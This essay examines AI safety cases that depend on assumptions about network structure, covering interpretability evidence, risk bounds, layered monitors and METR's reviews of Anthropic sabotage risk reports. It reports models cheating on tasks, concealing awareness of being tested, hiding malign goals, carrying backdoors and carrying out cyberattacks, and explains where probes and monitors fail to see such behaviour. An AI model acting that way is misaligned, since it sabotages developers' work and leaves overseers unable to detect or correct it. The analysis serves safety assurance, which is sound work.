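The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. Researchers may not be able to find it from limited data, and it may not work on new inputs. The maps in the experiments worked on new sentences but failed when every name in the test was new. Testing a map on inputs unlike those used to fit it is therefore a useful safeguard, as it is for a probe.

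Linear maps gave more informative results. In a model with 410 million parameters, a flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything. A linear map came close to a perfect fit only once training was complete, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. The statement "this network runs this algorithm" is therefore informative mainly because the map is restricted. However, Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify preferring linear maps, and even these sometimes scored higher than the model on the task. A linear restriction would also rule out any mechanism that the network stores non-linearly, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

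The dilemma is severe for a developer who wants to prove that a network contains no sabotage algorithm. A search with unrestricted maps could find such an algorithm even in a harmless network, while an unsuccessful search with linear maps shows only that the network doesn't run that algorithm in a linear form. The safety case should at least specify which maps the researchers allowed and report how well the same maps fit a network with random weights.

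### What observations, interventions and counterfactuals can support

Researchers can narrow down the explanations by choosing the right kind of evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks into the three levels of causal reasoning described by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one level can't by itself support a claim at a higher level. The paper's main example is a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its refusals.

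| Level | Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A probe predicts refusals from the activations at one layer | This layer contains information about refusal | Whether the model uses the information |
| Intervention | Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses | Refusal can be controlled from here, on average, for the prompts tested | Whether there are other routes to refusal, and whether the result holds for new jailbreaks |
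| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, a certain change would have made the model refuse | The change would have prevented this particular failure | Whether it would prevent any other |

Many safety arguments depend on the claim that a component is necessary, for instance that the assistant cannot deceive anyone without a certain circuit. Joshi and colleagues class necessity as a counterfactual claim and consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled examples to check them against. Producing a behaviour by intervening on a component shows that the component is sufficient, but other components may be sufficient too.

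Some counterfactuals are easier to test in a network than in a person. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. For example, to find out whether the assistant would have reported a failed check if it had not noticed that a person would read the log, a researcher has to decide which activations count as noticing and which to hold fixed while changing them. Other parts of the network may also respond to the change, as the experiments on self-repair showed.

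Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the assumptions under which the evidence would support only one explanation. If the mood of a text always varies with its topic in the researchers' data, no analysis of that data can separate the two. For the failed checks, the researchers would need pairs of sessions with identical logs, where the assistant has reason to expect a human reader in only one. If its reports are honest in both, the explanation based on being watched becomes less likely. These pairs can distinguish the two explanations the researchers thought of, but they cannot rule out a third that nobody has proposed.

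How fully researchers need to identify an explanation depends on its use. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier needs only a description that preserves which activations a flat boundary can separate. Steering requires identifying the right group of directions, and editing knowledge requires identifying each direction individually. Claiming that a network lacks something requires more than any of these, because the claim covers mechanisms the researchers did not look for and prompts they did not try.

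Published research often makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. For example, a paper might claim to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour when its experiment found one circuit and did not show that it was the only one. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings. Anyone writing a safety case should therefore rely on what a cited experiment did, not on how the abstract describes it.

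### Whether interpretability can prove absence

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. Researchers can collect evidence for or against a specific hypothesis about a model, but to show that it has no deception circuit, they would have to know that they had not missed one. It is unclear whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of the model would be enough. If understanding means variance explained, 99.99% would not be enough, because the backdoor signal in the example above is only one twenty-fifth of the remaining 0.01%.

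Nanda still wanted developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. This is consistent, because finding a dangerous mechanism requires much less than ruling one out. Researchers who find signs of deception can check them against the model's behaviour or with a second method, even if much of the network is still unexplained.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and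 doesn't directly reward true descriptions. If a description never mentions sabotage, that is only weak evidence that there is none, since the text could omit a small signal for the same reason a dictionary could.

Researchers might get stronger assurance by removing whatever they don't understand. If they understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception in it. This would work in the backdoor example because the reconstructed activations lack the signal. The developer would no longer have to prove that the unexplained part was harmless.

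Bushnaq's estimate suggests that running a model on reconstructions would have greatly reduced its performance in 2024, since doing so at just one layer lost most of the benefit of its training. The reconstruction might also contain more than researchers had understood. Researchers may label a direction "computer code", but later layers also receive the direction's exact strength and could use small differences in that number for something else. Harmless parts could also combine into a harmful plan.

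Another argument for optimism is that researchers may not need an approximation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a research essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network. After ordinary improvements to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the overall view as a working hypothesis.

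If this is right, it would help a great deal with coverage, because reading the neurons directly introduces no reconstruction error, though "most neurons" would still leave gaps in a very large model. It would help less with uniqueness, because Méloux and colleagues studied their networks neuron by neuron, without an autoencoder, and still found hundreds of consistent interpretations for a typical circuit.

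Some researchers think it is unnecessary to find every mechanism. They expect a nearly aligned model either to help its developers correct its remaining flaws or to hide them systematically, so they would measure only whether deception is common and rising or rare and falling. This approach relies on an assumption about how models develop. By this measure, an assistant that deceived people only in one rare situation would look safe.

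### The change of priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped focusing on ambitious reverse-engineering. Instead, it would work directly on safety problems and judge its progress by results on measurable tasks.

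Joshi and colleagues object that success on a chosen task is informative only if it also rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. On this view, the pragmatic approach still needs some assurance that an explanation is unique. The objection is strongest when a safety case extends a result to new conditions, and weaker when a developer uses a tool only under the conditions in which it was tested.

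Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on basic research into how models think and generalise. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but was having more success translating activations into text. Anthropic had begun to build monitors on tools that do this and run them in production, though the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

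One new priority is to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, such as cyberattacks that Claude and other AI systems have carried out on real targets. These investigations start from a known incident, so they don't require a search of the whole network. But they depend on the explanation being unique. Several accounts of what the model was "thinking" may fit the same incident, and a developer who trains against the wrong cause may leave the real one in place.

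The other main priority, monitoring for misaligned thoughts that a model does not put into words, depends more on coverage. Lindsey considers this monitoring increasingly urgent because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A developer who monitors activations instead of text no longer has to assume that the model must write down its plans, but does have to assume that the monitor can detect every kind of plan that matters.

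## Limiting the damage if an assumption is false

Testing can make a structural assumption more credible, but it is unlikely to make a developer certain that the assumption holds in a large model. A developer that still relies on the assumption needs to know how much harm could follow if it is false, and how to reduce that harm.

### Adding up the two branches

A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the risk on the condition that its own argument is sound. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), the chance of a mistake in the argument is usually far greater than one in a billion. The same reasoning applies to a single assumption. Let *p* be the chance that the assumption is false, *x* the risk if it is true and *y* the risk if it is false. Then

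*total risk = (1 − p)x + py*

The second term is the contribution of the failure branch, the set of cases in which the assumption is false.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the coding assistant has a 0.0001 chance of seriously sabotaging the company's code within a year if its deception always lies along the direction that the probe reads. If some of its deception takes another form, the chance is 0.05. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, which in practice would be a judgement and not a measurement. The total is

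*0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00009 + 0.005 = 0.00509*

This is about 51 times the risk that the company would report if it took the assumption for granted, and 98% of it comes from the case where the assumption is false. Even a perfect probe, one that reduced *x* to zero, would lower the total only to 0.005.

If the company will accept a total risk of at most 0.1%, it can look for better evidence until the chance that the assumption is false falls to about 1.8%. Or it can leave that chance at 10% and reduce the risk in the failure branch from 5% to 0.9%. It can also combine the two, for example by halving the chance to 5% and reducing the risk in the failure branch to 1.8%.

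If the risk is *x* when the assumption is true and *y* when it is false, a probability *p* that it is false adds *p(y − x)* to the risk. If *y* is close to *x*, the assumption hardly matters, however doubtful it is. Ord and colleagues' argument therefore matters most when someone claims that a risk is very low. When the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so a flawed argument is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it.

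One of their examples is a safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in which physicists put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk. Two other researchers found a flaw in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't show that the system is dangerous, but this one meant that the collider ran for five years with less support for its safety than its operators thought.

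### When nobody knows what happens in the failure branch

The figure of 5% is the hardest to justify, because it describes a network whose structure the researchers have misunderstood. If the company can't defend any figure, the cautious choice is to treat sabotage as certain in the failure branch. Setting *y* to 1 gives

*total risk ≤ x + p − xp*

which is about 0.1 in the example. The bound can never be lower than *p*, so further improvements to the probe hardly affect it.

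Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) derived this bound in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They considered an expert who states only their confidence that a system's failure rate is below some level. An expert who claims a rate below one in 10,000 must be 99.91% confident in that claim to justify a figure of one in 1,000. The company in the coding assistant example would likewise have to reduce the chance that its assumption is false to 0.09%. If it has evidence that the risk would be no more than 5% even when the assumption is false, that chance can be as high as 1.8%, about twenty times as much. Studying what would happen if the assumption failed can therefore be more useful than gathering further evidence that it holds.

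Bishop and colleagues found that the bound falls quickly once a system has worked without failure. If an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0005, the bound starts at 0.0105 and falls to 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. A system that failed on nearly every demand would have failed by then, so the worst case that still fits the evidence is much milder.

This result holds only if the test demands represent real use and the testers recognise every failure. A month without alarms from a deception probe doesn't meet the second condition, because any failures the probe missed would go uncounted. Early use would also be unrepresentative if the model were waiting for a better opportunity. The company can use a clean record to lower the bound only if it has another way to detect sabotage, such as an audit of the code.

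### Second lines of defence

Suppose the company adds a second layer of protection that misses one in ten acts of sabotage. Its effect on the total risk depends mostly on how well it works when the assumption is false.

| Missed if the assumption holds | Missed if it is false | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No second layer | No second layer | 0.00509 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.00051 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.00251 |
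| 10% | 100% | 0.00501 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.00059 |

A second layer that works equally well whether or not the assumption holds cuts the risk by 90%. One that relies on the same assumption as the probe cuts it by less than 2%. The layer in the last row is useless when the assumption holds, but it still cuts the risk by nearly 90%. A developer should therefore test a second layer on cases that the first one misses, such as model organisms trained to get past the probe.

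Average performance can hide a shared weakness. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of sabotage if an assumption holds and 90% if it is false, and the assumption again has a 10% chance of being false. Each monitor then misses 9.9% overall. Both miss the same act about 8% of the time, nearly always because the assumption is false. If their misses were independent, both would miss it only about 1% of the time.

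When a developer can't show that two layers fail independently, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends bounding the chance that both fail. If the layers fail with probabilities *a* and *b*, that chance is at most the smaller of the two. For the two monitors, the limit is 9.9%, so a cautious developer would assume that the second monitor adds no protection. Estimating the dependence from data is not a safe alternative, because *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that a guarantee based on a fitted model of dependence can exclude the true value, and that collecting more data doesn't correct this.

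Small tests also make a second layer look more effective than the evidence supports. In a hypothetical example from *R-BED*, harm follows in 12 of 40 trials without a control and in 1 of 80 with it. The control seems to reduce the rate of harm about 24-fold. But if we compare the highest plausible rate with the control to the lowest plausible rate without it, the data support only a reduction to 41% of the original rate.

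The British nuclear industry faced a similar problem with the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. According to Bishop and colleagues, the reactor's emergency shutdown software was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, and experts could not agree that the evidence showed it met this limit. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for a simpler hardware backup. The backup was useful because it did not depend on the software. The regulators accepted the less strict limit, and extensive testing later supported the claim that the software met it.

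### Two arguments for the same claim

Safety engineers also try to protect against flawed reasoning by supporting one claim with two arguments, which they call legs. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculated how much the second leg adds. In their example, a safety system must fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One leg is a long series of tests without a failure. It relies on an oracle, the method of judging whether the system responded correctly in each test. The other leg is a mathematical check that the system meets its specification, and this check is useful only if the specification is right. The legs are connected because the oracle is more likely to be wrong if the specification is wrong.

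In one case, each leg of a two-legged argument left a 12% doubt about the claim when used alone. If the doubts had been independent, using both legs would have reduced the doubt to 1.4%. Littlewood and Wright's model gave 4.5%, about three times as high.

In another case, they kept the chance of a wrong specification at 20% and changed only how the oracle behaved when the specification was wrong. The doubt remaining after both legs was 0.022% if the oracle was always right in those cases and 9.8% if it was always wrong. The evidence was the same each time, with 4,602 tests passed and a successful check, so the more than 400-fold difference came from how far the legs shared a weakness.

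Adding a second leg to a safety argument can even reduce confidence in its claim. In an example from Littlewood and Wright, 10,006 successful tests raised an expert's confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful mathematical check on its own raised it to 96.6%. The two together raised it to only 96.7%. The expert thought the system was very unlikely to be perfect, so a successful check made the expert suspect a bad specification that any system would satisfy. Littlewood and Wright note that some of the expert's beliefs may be unrealistic, but the same suspicion can be reasonable with a deception probe. If a probe flags nothing in a year, not even minor dishonesty that people noticed by other means, that is evidence that it doesn't work.

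*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives rules for combining confidence in the legs, depending on how they are related. If one leg gives 95% confidence, another gives 90%, and the doubts about them are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the weaker leg rules out only problems that the stronger one has already ruled out, the combined confidence stays at 95%. A developer can calculate both figures to see how much its case depends on the legs being independent. If deployment is safe only at 99.5% confidence, the case also rests on the assumption that they are.

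### Anthropic's three pillars

Anthropic had hoped to build a case of this type from three largely independent arguments: that its model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that the model did not intend any, and that the company would notice and stop an attempt. Bowman (2025), an Anthropic researcher who worked on the case, explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* why this plan did not work for Claude Opus 4.

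The argument from capability was doubtful because, without monitoring, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". The argument from intentions nearly worked, since Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign goals, but he could not rule out that something unusual in one conversation might make a model act out of character. The argument from control failed because neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer had all the necessary infrastructure, and difficult trade-offs with privacy and response time remained.

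Each pillar therefore fell short on its own, whether or not the pillars were independent. But when no single argument is strong enough, a safety case has to combine several weaker ones, and any assumption they share matters more.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) lists nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model tampering with safety research or stealing its own weights. It defends a few dozen smaller claims and combines them into a separate argument for each pathway. It concludes that the risk is "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal team and METR reviewed the report, and both disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion.

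Working through the pathways exposed shared weaknesses. Bowman describes a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to be critical in two or three of them. Many pathways can also depend on the same structural assumption. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used eight pathways, and several of its main claims depended on the company's models being unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If that were false, the absence of observed misbehaviour would be much weaker evidence for all of those claims. A list of pathways should therefore include the assumptions behind each one, so that reviewers can see which false assumptions would affect several pathways.

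### Narrower use, and checks outside the network

The simplest way to reduce the harm if the assumption is false is to let the model do less. If the company allows the coding assistant to work unattended on only a fifth of its code, and the risk falls in proportion, the total risk falls from 0.0051 to about 0.001. The company then meets its target without learning anything more about the network, but people must supervise the work on the other four-fifths or do it themselves. The risk will fall by less than four-fifths if the permitted code includes the most sensitive parts or lets the assistant reach the rest.

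A developer can start with narrow use and expand as experience accumulates. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how this works for aircraft. Critical systems in airliners must fail less than once in a billion hours, and testing one system for that long would take about 115,000 years. At first, though, regulators need assurance only for the first few aircraft and the first few months. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, *n* hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours, so each period of safe flying justifies a longer one.

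The method only partly carries over to AI. A fault in an aircraft's software can cause a failure while the fleet is still small, but a model with a hidden goal might behave well until the company gave it more access. Experience from low-stakes work is therefore weak evidence about high-stakes work if the model can tell the two apart. As with the conservative bound, the experience also counts only if the company would have noticed a failure.

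Checks that don't rely on assumptions about the network's structure help limit the damage. Engineers can restrict what the assistant can access, run its code in isolation and have people review its changes. These measures work the same way whether the network represents deception as a direction, a curve or something nobody has thought of. They can still fail, because reviewers get tired and a clever backdoor can look like an ordinary mistake.

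If reviewers read a random fifth of the assistant's changes and recognise half of the sabotaged ones they read, they catch any given act of sabotage 10% of the time. A plan that requires 20 separate acts then has only a 12% chance of escaping detection, while a plan that requires one act has a 90% chance. Random review therefore works well against harm that builds up but poorly against a single irreversible act, such as the theft of the model's weights. To prevent such an act, the company needs a barrier that applies every time, and it has to accept the delay it causes.

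### When to reopen the case

A safety case should list in advance the events that will require a review. Anthropic (2025) did this in practice with its pilot report, which it treated as covering Claude Opus 4.1, a later version of the model assessed, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. If a safety case rests on a structural assumption, the list should include a new model and a change in the training method. A change in method should require a review even if the new model looks similar in ordinary tests, because training could reward the model for avoiding a probe.

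Some triggers for reviewing a safety case have to be based on measurements of the assumption itself. The assumption that models must write out long reasoning weakened within months during 2026, and a company that reviewed its safety case only once a year could have missed this.

A probe can also become less accurate as the assistant's work changes. To check for this, the company can regularly test the probe on 60 new deceptive reports from model organisms and reopen the safety case if it misses three or more. If the probe's true miss rate is 1%, each test has about a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. If the miss rate has risen to 10%, each test has about a 95% chance of detecting the change. The test can't show whether the probe misses forms of deception that those reports don't include.

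Real incidents can reveal problems that planned tests miss. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it found that its pre-release audits had given no indication of misalignment this severe. It then added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise that a configuration error makes impossible to solve by permitted means. After such an incident, developers should re-examine every claim that relied on the earlier audits, as well as add new tests.

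A trigger is useful only if people act on it in time. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report re-examines an example from Barrett and colleagues, in which a company promises to take a dangerous AI system out of service within a week. The company must detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more day. The estimated chances of success are 48%, 81% and 56%, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded, so the whole process has about a 22% chance of working.

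Reopening a case is also slow. Anthropic took about six months to produce its first report, mostly because the team had to ask hundreds of people about who would notice a given problem and how quickly they would respond. The report came out at the end of October 2025, and Claude Opus 4 had been in use since May. Bowman expected later reports to be faster. Until they are, the company needs a safe setting to return to while it revises the case, such as requiring a person to approve every action. Otherwise, the model keeps its access while the company investigates a trigger.

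### Building the structure in

Developers can also try to make an assumption true by controlling how a network forms. Gradient routing, a training method from 2024, is meant to make networks modular. Training normally adjusts a network's weights slightly after each batch of examples. With gradient routing, developers choose which weights a given kind of example may change. If text about dangerous pathogens can change only one part of the network, developers can delete that part after training, which ideally removes the knowledge of those pathogens.

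Dangerous knowledge may be recoverable even if it was confined to known weights and then removed. Boglioni and colleagues confined details about invented people to known weights, and some removed email addresses still came back after fine-tuning, even when the unlearning method had changed the right weights. A network may also be able to infer dangerous facts from the harmless knowledge in its other parts.

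Routing replaces an assumption about the network with one about the labels on the training data, since developers must identify the dangerous text beforehand. Labels are easier to check than activations, but routing can only isolate what developers can recognise in the data. They could label a virology textbook, whereas an intention to deceive may arise during training without any examples to label.

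In 2025, OpenAI researchers described weight-sparse transformers, which are designed to be easier to explain. Training forces most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, the researchers could find small circuits and follow how they worked. These networks need much more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability, and they are far smaller than commercial models. The researchers also tried linking a sparse network to an ordinary one, so that people could use the first to understand the second. A safety case that did this would again depend on findings about the sparse network also being true of the ordinary one.

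Building structure into a network makes an assumption less likely to be false, but does little to limit the harm if it is. The developer must still run the same removal and intervention tests, because engineers' intentions for a part are not evidence of what it does.

### Proofs that don't depend on the guess

In each of these approaches, a wrong belief about the network can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Compact proofs, which Gross and others introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), avoid this by using the belief only to find a proof. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers turn their explanation of a network into a verifier, a program that takes the weights and the explanation and calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach.

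Gross and colleagues trained small networks to find the largest number in a list. Running such a network on every possible list proves how accurate it is, without any understanding of how it works. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four but more than a billion billion lists of ten. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. If researchers believe that one part of the network picks out the largest number and the rest hardly matters, the verifier can analyse that part closely and put a single worst-case limit on the effect of everything else.

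Suppose the important part always favours the right answer by at least 5 points. If the verifier calculates that the rest can shift the scores by at most 2 points, the network is right on every list. If the researchers were wrong and the rest can shift the scores by 8 points, the verifier will calculate a limit of at least 8 points, because it uses the actual weights. The proof then guarantees little or nothing, but any guarantee it does give is still true.

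In the earlier backdoor example, the sparse autoencoder gave no warning that its dictionary lacked the decisive signal. With this method, a verifier would have to calculate an upper limit on the effect of everything missing from the dictionary. If its inputs included the rare situation, that limit would be at least 10 points, more than the safe code's lead of 5, and the proof would fail. The developer would then know only that a backdoor had not been ruled out.

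Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations of a network led to tighter guarantees, so a loose guarantee suggests that the researchers have misunderstood or left out something important.

So far the method has worked on very simple networks. Those in the 2024 paper had a single attention-only layer and lacked other standard components of a language model. Even for these networks, the researchers could not greatly shorten the proof for one part, and the proofs did not lead to new insights about the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* cites follow-up work by Wu and others in 2024 and by Jaburi and others in 2025, but a safety case for a commercial model would need proofs about networks with many layers and billions of weights.

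The main obstacle is that small unexplained effects accumulate. Like interference between features, they mostly cancel if their signs are random, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all add up. Over many layers, its bounds quickly become too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case instead of the worst case. That might make the method practical for larger networks, but the guarantees would then assume that the unexplained effects mostly cancel, and a network with a hidden backdoor might violate that assumption.

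A proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove, and "does not sabotage the company's code" is harder to state mathematically than "outputs the largest number in the list". The computer scientist Cliff Jones, quoted in Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper, pointed out that one can prove that a program satisfies a formal specification, but not that the specification is useful. A developer could more realistically aim to prove something narrow about one component, such as a limit on how far a particular input can change a monitor's score. Even then, people would have to judge whether that limit is enough to keep the company's code safe.

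## How reviewers should weigh claims that depend on untested structure

A reviewer outside the team that wrote a safety case has to decide whether to believe it. The reviewer may work for a regulator, an independent evaluator or another part of the same company. Suppose the makers of the coding assistant submit a month of records in which the deception probe never raised an alarm. The reviewer can check the records but can't confirm that the probe would have raised an alarm if the assistant had deceived anyone.

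### Would the probe have fired?

Under Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, reviewers examine the logic of an argument before they attach numbers to it. The claim about the probe needs at least four premises:

1. Deception of the relevant kind appears along the direction that the probe reads.
2. The threshold is low enough for such deception to set off an alarm.
3. The probe ran in every session.
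4. Someone would have recorded the alarm.

If all four premises are true, the claim follows. The reviewer then searches for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. For example, if the logs show that the probe was off for three days, the developer can exclude those days from the claim. The first two premises are harder to defend, since Cooney and colleagues found that a probe that did well on instructed lies did little better than guessing on lies that models had learned in training. Any doubt that the developer can't remove goes on a list of residual doubts, with a reason for accepting it.

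If the reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four premises and the doubts are independent, confidence in the claim is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the doubts might be related, the reviewer can more cautiously add up the four doubts of 5%, which gives a confidence of at least 80%. Confidence in the claim can't exceed confidence in its weakest premise, so if the reviewer is only 60% sure that deception appears along the probe's direction, even perfect records of when the probe ran can't raise confidence in the claim above 60%.

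Eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, doesn't use probabilities. The reviewer lists reasons to doubt the claim and counts how many the developer has removed. A result of "eight of ten" doesn't mean that the claim has an 80% chance of being true. The eight might all be about lost alarms and wrong software versions, which an engineer could rule out in an afternoon. The other two might be that the assistant represents some kinds of deception differently and that the threshold is wrong for those kinds. The count also gets worse when a reviewer thinks of two more doubts, even though the system hasn't changed. The list of remaining doubts is therefore more useful than the count.

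### What the numbers are worth

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The template is for an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model isn't capable of causing the harm. Its two main claims are that the model would not make conventional attackers more dangerous in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

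Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a safety argument with seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, a reviewer would have to be 99.3% confident in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% combine to about 5%. Barrett and colleagues expected that developers would find it very hard to reach 99.3%, especially for judgements about the future, and that a full safety case would be harder still. They added that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence than a single chain of reasoning.

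They estimated confidence in individual components using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, read one another's reasoning and then revise. In their version, language models played all the experts. This makes the estimates reproducible and may let outsiders see the reasoning behind them, which is often impossible when a developer relies on its own staff's judgement.

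A reproducible estimate can still be wrong. Language models learn from much the same text, so a panel of them may share a mistake that a more varied group of people would notice. If a reviewer asked such a panel whether deception is a linear direction, the models would draw on the existing literature. Lee and colleagues found that much of that literature assumes the linear representation hypothesis to justify a method.

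Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If the forecaster has been wrong one time in 20 when predicting sun, we can be 95% confident in the next such prediction. Reviewers have no comparable record for structural assumptions. Nobody has watched hundreds of deception probes in commercial use and later found out which ones missed something, so 95% confidence in a probe is much closer to a guess.

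Graydon and Holloway showed in 2017 that proposed formulas for calculating confidence can give implausible results. Suppose one developer offers the single premise "the monitoring works", and a reviewer is 95% confident in it. A second, more careful developer splits the same premise into seven parts, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each. Multiplying these confidences gives the second developer only 70%. Averaging can give too much confidence. If a reviewer is 99% sure of nine premises and knows the tenth is false, the average is 89%, even though an argument that needs all ten has failed.

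Supporters of confidence scores have a partial answer to this. Assurance 2.0 requires the argument to be sound before anyone calculates confidence, so a reviewer would reject the argument with the false premise at once. That doesn't help the careful developer, whose score still depends on how finely they divide the argument. Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence figures are hard to justify, but that producing them can improve the safety case. For instance, estimates can help a developer decide which defeaters to investigate first. Their method considers how much each defeater could reduce confidence, whether it threatens the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove correct and how much work it would take to resolve.

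Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend that a developer who wants to argue for a particular probability include it in the claim. The developer would then have to use trials to support a claim such as "The probe misses at most 5% of false reports about failed checks", instead of saying "We are 95% confident in the probe", which a reviewer can't test.

### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

Standards for aircraft and car software specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so reviewers have had to use their own judgement. The clearest examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

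In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The assessment drew on interpretability investigations, simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside testing. In the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR's reviewers agreed that the assessment had found no such evidence, but they were "uncertain" about Anthropic's further claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.

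METR based its doubts on behaviour. It expected the model to recognise some test scenarios as artificial, and it listed misbehaviour that made it suspect the assessment had missed other problems. For example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. The reviewers didn't assess the interpretability evidence separately, so their agreement that the assessment found nothing doesn't mean they endorsed the white-box methods' ability to detect a hidden goal.

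In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR says Anthropic might have overstated the results of trials in which auditors found the flaws in model organisms. The flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was little evidence that the auditors would catch something rarer or more subtle. The review has no separate verdict on interpretability, but the same objection applies to a probe that has detected only obvious lies.

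METR was more systematic about unstated assumptions. In 2025 it gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One was that the model does not perform especially large amounts of computation between visible tokens, and that its only variable computation is the written reasoning METR had seen. A developer with a looped transformer might have to deny this assumption, which is close to the one about forward passes that Anthropic relied on in its April 2026 report.

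Another checklist item was about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR might have missed this mistake if it had read the report without questioning the company directly. METR also tried to verify the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it finished its review.

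In the same review, METR asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. This applies the removal test to evidence. The 2025 report had relied on the claim that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, where weaker safeguards might make sabotage easier. By March 2026, METR had noticed that this claim was missing from the new report, which substantially weakened the argument about sabotage at other developers. The claim wasn't about network structure, but a structural assumption could go missing between versions in the same way.

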